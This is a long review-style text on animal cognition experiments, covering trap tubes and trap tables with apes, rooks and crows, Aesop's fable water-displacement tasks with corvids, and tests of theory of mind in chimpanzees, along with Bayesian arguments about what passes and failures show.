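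Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of Cause-Effect Relations in a Tool-Using Task by Chimpanzees*, tested five chimpanzees, two of which learned to avoid the trap. With the trap off centre, one of these two lost the food only on its first trial, and the other lost it on three trials out of 30. Limongelli and colleagues took this as evidence of causal understanding rather than the distance rule. But chimpanzees following the avoidance rule would succeed too. The two chimpanzees might also have started with the distance rule and dropped it when it failed, since one made its only error on the first trial and the other made its first error on the second trial.

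Daniel Povinelli's group in Louisiana then tested four more chimpanzees. Only one, Megan, solved the original tube. When the researchers turned the trap upside down, Megan still put the stick in at the far end on 39 of 40 trials. They reasoned that an animal that understood the trap would have stopped avoiding it, and concluded that Megan did not understand it. In *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), Povinelli made this part of a larger claim that chimpanzees notice regularities and act on them, but do not reason about things they cannot observe, such as gravity and force.

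### Avoiding a harmless trap costs nothing

The upside-down trap is a seriously flawed test because both ends of the tube work, so an animal loses nothing by carrying on as before, whatever it understands. Psychologists at the University of Redlands in California demonstrated this problem in 2005 by giving trap tubes to ten undergraduates. With working traps, the students got every solvable problem right. With harmless traps and the food nearer one end, they pushed from the far end on 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. They seem to have chosen the shorter route for the food, because they pushed from each end equally often when it was in the exact centre.

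The same psychologists showed 19 students drawings of a trap table. On a trap table, two rakes lie side by side, each with a piece of food in front of it, and a hole on one side can swallow the food as the rake drags it in. In the drawings the hole was out of the food's path. Still, 15 students in one version and 16 in the other chose the side without a hole, and nearly all of them explained that this made losing the food less likely. Povinelli's six chimpanzees had shown no significant preference on the equivalent problems. If avoiding a harmless hole were a sign of not understanding holes, the chimpanzees would come out ahead of the students. (Most of the chimpanzees had done poorly on the basic trap table too, so they may simply have been guessing.)

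We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence is lost. Suppose *support* and a simple rule are equally probable at first, and an animal following the rule uses the far end on 98 per cent of trials. If animals that understand traps choose ends at random, ten uses of the far end in a row reduce the probability of *support* from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If they instead use the far end 90 per cent of the time, as the students did, the same ten trials reduce the probability only to about 30 per cent.

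A result is more useful when an animal that has learned to avoid a working trap stops avoiding it once it is harmless, because neither simple rule predicts this. *Tubes, Tables and Traps* (Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares, 2008) describes a 2006 experiment by Mulcahy and Call in which three of ten great apes solved a modified tube. The behaviour of these three with the trap inverted ruled out that they were merely using its position as a cue.

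### Two traps and seven rooks

Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks*, called the usual control conceptually flawed and replaced it with a tube that has two traps, only one of which catches food. In one version, the harmless trap is closed at the top, so the food slides across it. In another, it has no bottom, so the food falls through and the bird picks it up below. A bird that chooses the wrong direction now loses the food, and simply avoiding traps doesn't help it choose, because there is one on each side.

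Rooks do not use tools in the wild, but seven of the eight birds quickly solved the initial task, a far higher success rate than in the earlier studies. However, they may have learned only what the dangerous trap looks like, as they might learn to avoid a red lid, without knowing what makes it dangerous. If so, they should fail when the traps look different but work in the same way, whereas rooks that understand support should still succeed.

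All seven rooks carried the solution over to a tube that resembled the first one. Six of them failed on tubes that worked on the same principle but looked different. The seventh passed, which is weak evidence that a rook can learn more than the look of a trap. In a separate study from 2007, three of seven rooks solved a version of the original tube that did not require them to handle a tool actively, but none of the three passed the transfer tests. For most rooks, then, a good memory for which traps are bad is the capability that would best predict their behaviour in a new tube.

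### From tube to table

A stronger transfer test changes the whole apparatus. New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, have passed one. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews the experiments, which Taylor led in 2009. Three of six crows learned to solve a trap tube. The researchers then removed features the crows might have been relying on, such as a blue rim around the hole, and the three birds still succeeded. When the researchers inverted the tube, the birds showed no significant preference for either end. Finally, the researchers gave the three birds a trap table, which looks very different from a tube but also requires avoiding a hole, and all three solved it.

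Crows might solve the table simply because they avoid holes, whatever they learned from the tube. To check, the team gave the table to eight crows that had never seen the tube, with 20 trials each. None scored above chance. Of the 14 crows tested on the table, only the three that had solved the tube succeeded. If success on the two tasks were unrelated, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 364. Those three birds could have been better learners in general, but half of the first six crows solved the tube, so a few of the other eight were probably equally good learners. Experience with the tube therefore probably helped the three crows solve the table.

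The crows had learned something that carried over from tubes to tables, but their failure on one of the transfer tubes suggests it was not that unsupported food falls. This tube had two holes, one with a base and one without. Food pulled into the hole with a base stayed trapped, while food pulled into the other fell through. A crow that understood support should have worked out that it now had to avoid the hole with the base.

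The best description of the crows' capability lies between the avoidance rule and the support hypothesis. They seem to have learned to avoid dragging food into a hole in the surface it is moving along. That would predict success on the table, indifference to a hole in the roof of a tube, and failure when the base matters, which is what happened. This match is weaker evidence than it would be if the description had come before the results. The description also makes further predictions, for example that these crows would avoid a gap between two shelves but ignore a missing floor under a hole they had learned to use.

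Taylor concludes that there is no evidence that crows reason about gravity, but that it is too early to say they can't. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, 2011) discusses why the question is hard to settle. Natural selection may have prepared animals to attend to the visible features that usually matter, such as breaks in a surface. Such an animal would behave much like one that understood the physics, at least in the settings its ancestors lived in.

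Great apes gave a different result. Martin-Ordas and colleagues tested 20 chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and gorillas on a trap tube and on a trap platform, a U-shaped tray on which the ape had to move food away from a gap and down one arm. They designed the two tasks to be equivalent, with the same 8 centimetres between food and trap. They gave nearly every ape 36 trials on each task and predicted that apes good at one would be good at the other.

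Apes that solved the platform task were little more likely than the others to solve the tube. Twelve apes solved the platform and eight solved the tube. Five solved both, and about 4.8 would be expected to if success on the two tasks were unrelated. The correlation between the scores was 0.13. The chimpanzee Trudi was right on every platform trial but on only 58 per cent of tube trials, while Sandra scored 47 per cent on the platform and 78 per cent on the tube.

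A prediction from an inferred capability failed here, though not conclusively. With 20 apes, an observed correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5, and each ape's score is noisy after only 36 trials. *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas and Call, 2009) compared performance on four trap tasks and did find positive correlations between some of them. It suggests that apes know something about how traps affect slow-moving, unsupported objects, but that this knowledge may not be abstract enough to support broad analogies.

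The crows and apes had different training, so their results are not a sound basis for concluding that crows transfer better. The three crows had mastered the tube and worked through several altered versions of it before they saw the table, which may have taught them what to ignore. Most of the apes had encountered trap tasks before, but in this study they had no comparable series of altered tubes.

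### When the tool gets in the way

Apes may also do badly on a trap task because of the movement it requires. Most prefer to pull food towards them, but the original tube is so narrow that they can only push it away. In Mulcahy and Call's experiment, apes that solved a wider tube, where they could pull or push, failed when they could only push. Their failure with the narrow tube was therefore a poor guide to what they knew about traps.

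Small changes to the trap table have similar effects. In *Task Constraints Mask Great Apes' Ability to Solve the Trap-Table Task*, Girndt, Meier and Call (2008) tested 37 great apes. The apes avoided the trap, even on the first trial, when they could put the tool on the table themselves. They did not avoid the same trap when the tools were already lying in position, as in Povinelli's version.

Völter and Call (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes*, compared apes that used a stick with apes that used their fingers to steer food through an upright maze with traps on several levels. The apes that used their fingers did better. Völter and Call think that controlling a stick is a second task that leaves an ape with less attention for the traps. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of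 Water Displacement*, give this as one reason for moving to a different test, noting that every subject passed a version of the trap problem that required no tool.

The clear tube may also cause trouble. It keeps the food in full view, which could draw an animal's attention away from the trap, and the sight of food moving can trigger behaviour that interferes with the solution. Parrots had mostly failed the trap tube. Rössler and Auersperg (2022), in *Recent Developments in Parrot Cognition*, describe how O'Neill and colleagues redesigned the problem for two species of macaw as a trap table with no tool and no transparent material. If the tool or the clear tube had kept parrots from showing that they understood traps, the macaws should have shown it on the table. The macaws learned to solve the new task, but O'Neill and colleagues found no sign that they understood how the traps worked, so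 their success looked like ordinary learning.

### Canes

If an animal understands how a tool acts on food, it should cope with changes in the tool's arrangement. Teschke, Wascher and colleagues (2013) used this idea to compare species in *Did Tool-Use Evolve with Enhanced Physical Cognitive Abilities?*. In their cane task, a bird chooses between two hooked canes. One cane has food inside its hook, so pulling it brings the food along. The food by the other cane lies outside the hook and stays behind when the bird pulls.

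Teschke and colleagues tested the hypothesis that tool use evolved together with a better grasp of physical problems. If so, tool-using species should beat their non-tool-using relatives on the cane task but not on general learning tasks. Five of eight New Caledonian crows solved the cane task within 180 trials. None of seven carrion and hooded crows did, although they learned a simple colour discrimination just as fast. These results matched the prediction, but a comparison of two finch species did not. Woodpecker finches, which probe for insects with twigs and cactus spines, did no better on most physical tasks than the small tree finch, a close relative that uses no tools.

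*Transfer of Physical Understanding in a Non-Tool-Using Parrot* (2016) reports that vervet monkeys, which rarely use tools in the wild, outperformed chimpanzees on a trap table, although Martin-Ordas and colleagues describe the two performances as comparable. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue more generally that researchers shouldn't expect the skills that go together in people to go together in other animals. Inferring that an animal is good at physical problems because it uses tools assumes that those two skills go together.

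The birds that solved the cane task then faced four altered versions, with up to 20 trials on each:

| Stage | New Caledonian crows | Woodpecker finches |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 5 of 8 | 8 of 12 |
| Transfer 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Transfer 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Transfer 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth version, the food lay inside the hook of both canes, so birds could no longer use the original difference to choose which cane to pull, and no bird passed. The results in the other three versions are inconsistent enough to suggest that most birds had learned something about how the right choice looked. But the criterion of 15 correct choices in 20 is demanding, and a bird that worked out a new version halfway through would have counted as failing it. The gap between crow species on the original task is evidence of a difference, but we can infer little from it about how either species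 would do with an unfamiliar tool.

### Tools to get tools

New Caledonian crows can also use one tool to fetch another. Some researchers took this as a sign of reasoning by analogy, in which a crow that knows a stick can reach food works out that a stick can also reach another stick. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, tested that explanation against a simpler one called chaining, in which an animal joins actions it has learned separately. Pigeons that have separately learned to push a box and to climb on a box will sometimes combine the two to reach a target, while pigeons that have learned only one do not. Crows that had practised each step might be doing the same.

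Wimpenny and colleagues put food deep inside a tube, left a short stick on the table, and put longer sticks inside other tubes. In the hardest condition, the short stick could reach only medium sticks, a medium stick could reach the long one, and only the long one could reach the food. Three of the six crows had previously pulled sticks out of tubes with their beaks. The other three had not, though they had used a stick to get food. Both groups should succeed if crows reason by analogy, but only the practised group should succeed if they chain habits.

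All three practised crows used tools in sequence on their first trials, and one of them, Betty, solved the three-tool problem every time. The unpractised crows used one stick to fetch another on only 4 of their first 20 trials, and did not reach the food on any of them. Two of the unpractised birds weaken the apparent case for chaining. Barry began to succeed after more trials, and Kenny ignored the sticks even when they stuck out of the tubes within reach of its beak. Kenny may have learned during training that these tubes were always empty and not worth visiting, so its failure is very weak evidence about reasoning.

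Even the successful crows did not seem to plan the whole sequence. When only one of the four hidden sticks was long enough, the first one they tried on the food was the right one in 5 of 10 trials, and in 2 of 10 in the three-tool condition. With no food in the apparatus, a practised crow named Uék still pulled out sticks and poked them into the empty food tube. However, Wimpenny and colleagues noted that reflections on the acrylic tubes may have made it hard for the crows to see how long the sticks were.

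A second experiment replaced the tubes with wire mesh, which the birds could look through from above. It also changed the training, so that the crows learned to take food and stones from the frames but never sticks. All three crows tested solved the three-tool problem at least some of the time, including Corbeau, which had not taken part in the first experiment. Corbeau's success is hard to explain by chaining alone. The crows also went for the sticks first more often when the food was deeper. They still chose sticks imperfectly. One bird preferred long sticks whatever the task, another learned to choose them, and only Pierre seemed to adjust its choice to the task. In the first experiment, Pierre had also twice left the room during three-tool trials and come back with a twig long enough to skip a step.

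Wimpenny and colleagues found no firm evidence of analogical reasoning or human-like planning. Ten years later, in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues placed each stage of a metatool problem out of sight of the others and added distracting apparatuses. The crows had to keep the food in mind while fetching a stick, which the earlier design did not require. They still solved the problem, and Gruber and colleagues conclude that crows can plan three actions ahead.

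### Reading a pass and a failure

Povinelli remains unconvinced that any of these tests can reveal abstract reasoning. Povinelli and Henley (2020) object that a transfer test has to be similar enough to earlier tasks for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that only reasoning will solve it, and that researchers have no principled way of deciding how similar it should be. If the animal passes, the tasks may have looked more alike to it than they do to us. A related worry, which also comes up in research on whether apes understand other minds, is that one can always invent a behavioural rule after the fact to explain the animal's success.

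The objection is strong against the conclusion that an animal reasons about gravity, but weaker against the more modest claim that something learned on one apparatus will help on another. The eight crows that had never seen the tube gave Taylor's team a baseline for the trap table, and the difference from that baseline doesn't depend on how similar a person thinks tubes and tables are. Passing a transfer test therefore supports predictions about other tasks that share the feature the animal was using. To identify that feature, researchers need variants that even a successful animal might fail, such as the hole without a base.

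A failed transfer test is harder to read, because the animal may lack the knowledge or may be unable to use it with that apparatus. Suppose that an animal that understands traps passes a well-designed test with probability 0.9, and an awkward one, with a narrow tube or a long stick, with probability 0.4. An animal that has only learned a rule passes either with probability 0.1. Starting from even odds, the results change the probability that the animal understands traps as follows:

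| Test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Well designed | 90% | 10% |
| Awkward | 80% | 40% |

When an apparatus is awkward to use, a failure is much weaker evidence about an animal's abilities, though a pass is almost as strong as it would otherwise be. Many of the early failures on the trap tube belong in the bottom right cell of the table.

Researchers can try to rule out such problems in advance. Martin-Ordas and colleagues first gave every ape at least ten trials on each apparatus without a trap, to make sure that it could handle the stick. If Völter and Call are right about divided attention, that check is too easy, since an ape may handle a stick well until it also has to watch for a hole. Researchers could instead give the same trap problem to apes with and without a stick, and count failure as evidence about what apes understand about traps only if they also fail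 without one.

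## Crows raising the water level: causal understanding or learned preference

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. In the laboratory version, a piece of meat floats on a cork in a clear tube, just out of the bird's reach, and the bird can bring it closer by dropping objects into the water. Researchers first gave this task to rooks in 2009, and it soon became a popular alternative to the trap tube. They wanted to know whether birds understand displacement, which is how an object raises the water level by pushing water aside.

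### What an understanding of displacement predicts

An object dropped into a tube of water raises the level by

h = V / A

where V is the volume of water that the object pushes aside and A is the area of the tube's cross-section. An object that sinks pushes aside its own volume. One that floats pushes aside only its own weight in water, which for a block of polystyrene is almost nothing.

A bird that understood this should choose sinking objects over floating ones, and solid objects over hollow frames that let the water through. It should choose water over sand, because a stone lies on top of sand. It should also prefer a narrow tube to a wide one, since the same object raises the water further when the cross-sectional area A is smaller. But if the water in the narrow tube is so low that the food will never come within reach, the bird should switch to the wide one.

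The last test, the U-tube, has three upright tubes in a row. The food floats in the middle one, which is too narrow for stones, and a pipe hidden under the base joins it to one of the outer tubes, so a stone dropped into that outer tube raises the food. A bird that understands displacement has no reason to prefer either outer tube at first, and then sees a stone in one tube raise the food in another, which seems impossible. It might infer a hidden pipe, or the strange effect might put it off, so it could succeed or fail. A bird that just repeats whatever brings the food closer should succeed.

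### The first 2014 study

In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert and colleagues gave wild-caught New Caledonian crows all these choices. As far as anyone knows, these crows do not drop stones into water in the wild, so the team first taught six of them to drop stones down a dry tube. The weight of the stones tipped a platform and released food. One stone was enough at first, and later it took two to four. Each crow then had 20 trials on each task, with the tasks always in the same order, though two birds lost interest during the experiment.

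| Choice | Rise per object | Crows | Correct drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | 3–4 mm or none | 6 | 76% |
| Sinking or floating object | 6 mm or under 1 mm | 6 | 88% |
| Solid or hollow object | 7 mm or 2 mm | 5 | 89% |
| Narrow or wide tube, equal water levels | 8 mm or 2 mm | 5 | 39% |
| Wide tube with high water or narrow tube with low water | 2 mm or 8 mm, but only the wide tube can pay | 4 | 87% |
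| U-tube | Food rises or stays put | 4 | 49% |

The 39 per cent figure understates how well the crows did, because getting the food took about seven objects in the wide tube and two in the narrow one. A crow that picked a tube at random and stayed with it would have put only 22 per cent of its objects into the narrow tube. The first drop of each trial is a fairer measure, and it went into the narrow tube 56 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance.

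When the water levels differed, every crow first dropped at least three objects into the narrow tube, where they were useless, but learned to avoid it within 11 trials. The crows showed no sign of learning on the U-tube. Jelbert and colleagues concluded that crows have a "sophisticated, but incomplete" understanding of displacement, comparable to that of children aged five to seven. They suggested that this understanding might have hindered the crows on the U-tube by making the correct answer look impossible.

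### Two simpler explanations

The crows may prefer handling some objects to others. They had trained with stones, and a solid block is more like a stone than a wire frame is. This would explain why no crow chose a hollow object first, but it cannot explain why they preferred water to sand, since the stones were the same for both tubes.

The crows may also have learned from watching the food. Each correct drop moves the meat a few millimetres closer, and a bird that repeats whatever moved it will improve without knowing anything about volume. This explains the gradual improvement with sand and with unequal water levels, but it also predicts success on the U-tube task, which the crows failed. Together, the two explanations account for nearly all the crows' successes, and the only evidence against these explanations comes from the failures.

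### Rewarding the same objects under an arbitrary rule

If crows merely associate certain objects with food, it shouldn't matter why the objects and the food go together. Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011) tested this in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*. The crows did not drop stones into the water unprompted, but learned to after accidentally knocking some in. When they could then choose between large and small stones, they chose large ones for 88 per cent of their first 20 drops.

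Next, three of the crows searched for food hidden in one of two horizontal tubes. A large stone always lay in front of the tube with the food, and a small stone lay in front of the other. The crows chose correctly on only 46 per cent of trials and did not improve over 20 trials, although they had earlier learned to use the tube's colour to find food in the same kind of set-up.

A second version was less informative. It marked the food with the water-filled tube and the empty choice with the sand-filled one. The crows searched correctly on 56 per cent of trials, but only 58 per cent of their first 20 stone drops had gone into the water, so they had little preference to carry over. Taylor and colleagues concluded that association alone could not explain the crows' choices.

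The search task had removed both the causal link between stone and food and the sight of the food coming closer. Earlier experiments with Eurasian jays separated these two factors. Cheke, Loissel and Clayton (2012), in *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?*, recount that two of four jays learned to choose water over sawdust, and sinking objects over floating ones, while the other two took no interest. These jays could also learn an arbitrary rule if a hidden experimenter moved the food closer after each correct drop. They could not learn when choosing the correct tube was rewarded just as often but the food did not move closer.

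The crows may therefore have failed the search task because nothing moved, rather than because the rule made no causal sense. The jays, however, failed the U-tube task, where the food moves, even with twice as many trials as on the original task. Cheke and colleagues infer that birds learn from movement, and that a plausible mechanism speeds up this learning while an implausible one slows it down. This is reasonable, but the claim about mechanisms depends heavily on one apparatus and a few birds.

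### The second 2014 study

Four months after the first study, an overlapping team (Logan, Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) published *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, which changed several of the first study's conclusions. The team worked with eight new crows, two of which refused to drop stones into water.

In the first study, crows had 12 objects, enough to get the food from either tube. Jelbert and colleagues considered whether this gave the crows too little reason to prefer the narrow tube, but thought it unlikely, partly because crows in earlier studies had preferred large stones to small ones. Logan and colleagues gave their crows four objects, enough to succeed only in the narrow tube. Four of six crows preferred it, and three of those four switched to the wide tube when its water was higher. At least some crows can therefore take account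 of a tube's width.

This doesn't show that the crows understood why the width matters. Across the two tube-width tests, their first choices were right 5 times out of 10, and they improved with practice. With only four objects, the crows had more reason to choose well, but the difference between the tubes was also easier to learn, since the wide tube no longer gave any reward.

For the U-tube, the team moved the two options further apart, from 7 to 30 centimetres, and gave each outer tube its own narrow tube of food. One of the five crows, Kitty, learned to use the connected pair. The team then removed the coloured marks that had distinguished the pairs and uncovered the connecting pipe. If Kitty had worked out that the tubes were connected, seeing the pipe should have helped, but all five crows performed at chance. Kitty had probably learned which colour went with food. However, the birds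 rarely bent down to look at the pipe, so their failure is poor evidence about whether crows could understand a connection they had seen.

The strongest evidence against the original interpretation came from the dry platform. Solid and hollow objects of equal weight work equally well there, so understanding displacement would give a crow no reason to prefer either. The crows, including three that had not yet used the water tube, chose solid objects 95 per cent of the time. The earlier finding that crows chose solid objects 89 per cent of the time in water is therefore very weak evidence that they understand volume.

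### What a failure counts against

A hypothesis about a capability predicts behaviour only when combined with other premises, which philosophers of science call auxiliary assumptions. A crow that can tell which tube works better will choose the narrow one only if it can see the difference in width, cares about saving effort and isn't confused by the layout. If the crow doesn't choose the narrow tube, any of these assumptions may be false.

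Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a crow can tell which tube works better and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that it will bother to choose when both tubes eventually yield the reward. It passes only if both are true. A failure then lowers the probability of each from 50 to 33 per cent, so the experimenter should doubt the crow's motivation as much as its ability. If using four objects raises the chance that it will bother to choose from 50 to 95 per cent, a failure is much stronger evidence about ability, lowering the probability that the crow can tell which tube works better from 50 to about 5 per cent.

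Interpreting the U-tube test required more assumptions. A crow has to watch both the tube that takes the stone and the tube that holds the food, while a child can step back and see both. The crows that reached the U-tube in the first study had also done 100 earlier trials, and they increasingly dropped everything on one side. Jelbert and colleagues acknowledged that divided attention was a problem and called for a version with everything in the bird's line of sight. Any of these factors could have held the crows back, rather than the limited causal understanding they suggested.

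Inferring understanding from a crow's successful choice of sinking objects also assumes that the bird had no earlier preference for them. Logan and colleagues had checked which objects their crows approached first to take food, and found no preference. But a crow may approach two objects equally readily and still prefer to pick up and drop one of them.

### Training crows to prefer the wrong object

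*Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* (Miller, Jelbert and colleagues, 2016) tested for that kind of preference with a dispenser that gave food for any object the bird dropped in. Five new crows chose a sinking object before a floating one on 29 of 30 trials, and a solid object before a hollow one on 29 of 30. The researchers then rewarded only floating or hollow objects until the crows preferred those, and gave them the water tube. If the crows understood displacement, and could set aside what they had just learned, they should have gone back to the objects that worked in the tube.

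| Correct drops | After training on the wrong object | Crows in the two 2014 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking, first 5 trials | 31% | 71% |
| Sinking, first 20 trials | 53% | 85% |
| Solid, first 5 trials | 52% | 95% |
| Solid, first 20 trials | 69% | 92% |

The crows did eventually learn to choose the better objects, so preference alone cannot explain their choices. To find out what they were learning, Miller and colleagues gave four of them new sinking objects with a tube that leaked, and new floating objects with a tube that an experimenter topped up with water from a syringe. The floating objects therefore brought food and the sinking ones did not, but only because of the syringe and the leak. Over five trials with an ordinary tube, which had neither, the crows dropped floating objects 120 times and sinking ones 19 times. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the crows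 could fish out floating objects and drop them again.

Children aged five to nine chose sinking objects on 80 per cent of drops in their first five trials, and training some of them to prefer floating objects made no significant difference. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the crows may have had some understanding but been unable to suppress a habit that had just earned them food. Because that explanation needs an extra assumption, the simpler conclusion is that a crow's recent rewards predict its choices better than an understanding of displacement does.

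### Few birds, many tests

Ghirlanda and Lind (2017) reanalysed the published data in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning…*, also attributed the birds' success to trial and error, after counting every dropped object as a chance to learn. Their team, which included Daniel Povinelli, a sceptic about the trap-tube experiments, pooled five papers covering 28 rooks, jays and crows, with a median of four birds per task.

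In the choice between water and sand, the odds that an average bird would choose water started at about 0.53 to 1 and rose by about 4 per cent with each drop. At that rate, a bird reaches even odds after about 16 drops and chooses water about 86 per cent of the time after 63. This looks more like gradual learning than applying existing knowledge. In the pooled data, however, the birds preferred solid objects from the start and did not improve, as we would expect if they already had that preference.

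Hennefield and colleagues also tested for transfer, since a bird that understood displacement on one task should do better on the next. They found no significant effect of task order. When they left out the tasks that most birds failed, the odds of a good choice rose by a factor of 1.43 with each later task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.99 to 2.08. That interval is compatible with anything from no transfer to a good deal of it, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence against transfer.

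Samples this small also limit what we can learn by comparing the two 2014 studies. None of the five crows in the first study passed the test with equal water levels, but four of the six in the second did. If the changes had made no difference, the chance of all four successes falling in the second group would be about 1 in 22, so the number of objects probably did matter. On the U-tube, none of four crows succeeded in the first study and one of five, Kitty, did in the second. A single success had a better than even chance of falling in the second group even if the spacing made no difference, so hers is very weak evidence that it mattered. The four failures in the first study are also weak evidence about the species, because even if half of all crows could solve the U-tube, four would all fail 1 time in 16.

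Using the same birds throughout makes the results harder to interpret. Four passes in a row by one crow are not independent results, because a single keen or stubborn bird can affect all of them. Birds that lose interest drop out, so the later tasks test an unusually persistent group. Results also vary between species. *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality in Aesop's Fable* reports a negative result for jays, but it tested only two birds.

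Hennefield and colleagues doubt that this task can ever separate causal reasoning from trial and error. If a bird chooses correctly from the first drop, a critic can attribute its success to an existing preference, and if it improves over time, a critic can attribute the improvement to learning from the food's movement. They want each side to predict how fast a bird should learn under its account.

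Hiding the rising food from the bird would at least test the feedback account. A bird that depends on seeing the food rise should stop learning which tube or object works, while one that understands displacement should continue to learn. Miller and colleagues proposed such a test in 2016, before anyone had tried it on birds or children. Children have since passed it, according to *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop’s Fable tasks* (2017).

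## Seeing and believing: do apes and language models represent other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing, wanting and believing, to others and so predict what they will do. The primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have it, and researchers still disagree. As with the crows that dropped stones into water, a learned rule might produce the same behaviour as understanding, but the two are harder to tell apart in chimpanzees. An experimenter can test a crow's preference for solid objects without any water, but a chimpanzee can only learn what another animal sees from some outward sign, such as which way that animal is facing.

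### A rule for every success

Around 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and colleagues made low-ranking chimpanzees compete with dominant ones for food. The subordinates were more likely to go for food that the dominant chimpanzee could not see or had not watched an experimenter hide. The researchers took this as evidence that chimpanzees know what others see.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that any result of this kind has another explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

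1. Nobody can observe seeing itself, so a chimpanzee that credits a dominant with having seen the food must start from something observable, such as the dominant having faced the food.
2. The chimpanzee could therefore use a rule about the observable sign alone, such as "leave food that a dominant has faced".
3. This rule leads to the same behaviour as an idea of seeing.
4. So the behaviour is no evidence that the chimpanzee has an idea of seeing.

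Extra controls don't settle whether chimpanzees represent what others have seen or only predict behaviour from observable cues. Povinelli and Vonk predicted that "control will chase control with no end in sight". In one of Hare's controls, a dominant chimpanzee watched food being placed, but a different dominant then came in. Subordinates were bolder in going for the food than when the dominant that had watched came in. A chimpanzee could do this just by expecting animals that had been present and facing the food to go after it, and others not to.

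They think chimpanzees group many particular movements under general headings, such as "threat display", and form expectations about what follows, rather than learning one reflex at a time. Humans do this too, but may also have evolved a habit of explaining the same behaviour by mental states. If so, people would see a theory of mind in any animal that behaved like a human, whether or not it had one.

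This would make the question untestable if sceptics could choose the rule after seeing each result, since some rule will fit any finite set of observations. But a rule stated in advance can be tested, because it predicts what the animal will do when the familiar signs are missing. The second step also assumes more than it seems to. To work out that a dominant has seen the food, a chimpanzee must notice which way the dominant faced, but it need not have learned that dominants who face food go on to take it. An animal with an idea of seeing could predict that the dominant will take the food even in a situation it had never met, while an animal with only rules would already need the right rule.

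In a related reply, Halina (2015) argues in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* that the mere availability of an alternative explanation does not cancel an experiment's support for mindreading, and that the alternatives lack such support. This seems right about rules invented to fit a result, but a rule that predicted the result deserves as much credit as mindreading does.

The psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested looking for a single internal variable that connects many signs with many responses. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* considers this proposal the closest thing to common ground. If a chimpanzee recognises five signs that a rival has seen something and has four ways of responding, linking each sign to each response takes 20 links, while linking them all through one variable takes nine. Povinelli and Vonk already accept that chimpanzees have such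 variables, but counting links can't answer their question of whether the variable stands for a mental state or only for a type of behaviour.

### The goggles test

In a 1990 experiment, Povinelli's group trained chimpanzees to choose between two people who pointed at different containers. One, the Knower, had been in the room when the food was hidden, and the other, the Guesser, had been outside. In the transfer test, both stayed in the room, but the Guesser had a paper bag over his head. The chimpanzees did well over the 30 test trials as a whole, but they began at chance. They had probably learned a new rule about bags during the trials, which a better test had to prevent.

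Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, proposed a version that would prevent this:

1. The chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that differ visibly only in the colour of their rims. One pair is opaque and the other lets light through. It never sees anyone else wear either pair.
2. It learns to follow the Knower's pointing rather than the Guesser's.
3. On occasional test trials, both people stay in the room and put on goggles while someone hides the food. The experimenters do not reward one choice more than the other, so the animal cannot learn the answer.

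A chimpanzee that relies on rules about how others behave has no reason to prefer either person, because it has never seen what people do in red or blue goggles. One that uses its own experience of the goggles to work out what others see should follow the person in the see-through pair. Half the animals would get opaque red goggles and half opaque blue ones, so a preference for one colour could not produce the result.

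Povinelli and Vonk endorsed the same logic, using red and blue buckets that go over the head, with only one colour see-through. They wrote that if a chimpanzee begged from the person wearing the see-through bucket, they would be highly confident that it represented that person as seeing. Their position was therefore testable, at least in 2003.

But a chimpanzee might pass this test without any idea of what seeing is like. It could learn that the red goggles block the path between eyes and objects, as a wall does, and then apply a rule it already has about people whose path is blocked. This line-of-sight hypothesis makes the same prediction as mindreading, so a pass is evidence against rules tied to familiar behaviour but does not distinguish between these two hypotheses.

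### Masks and boxes

In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) ran two tests with chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees spent eight minutes with a face mask that was either opaque or made of see-through fly screen. An experimenter then held up a mask and turned towards one of two cameras. Chimpanzees that used their own experience should have followed her "gaze" less often when they had learned that the mask was opaque. But they looked at the correct camera on about 60 per cent of trials in both conditions.

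Infants aged 18 months had passed a similar test with blindfolds. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze may take chimpanzees so little time and effort that they do it without considering what the other individual can see. If so, the test could not have revealed their ability to consider what others see.

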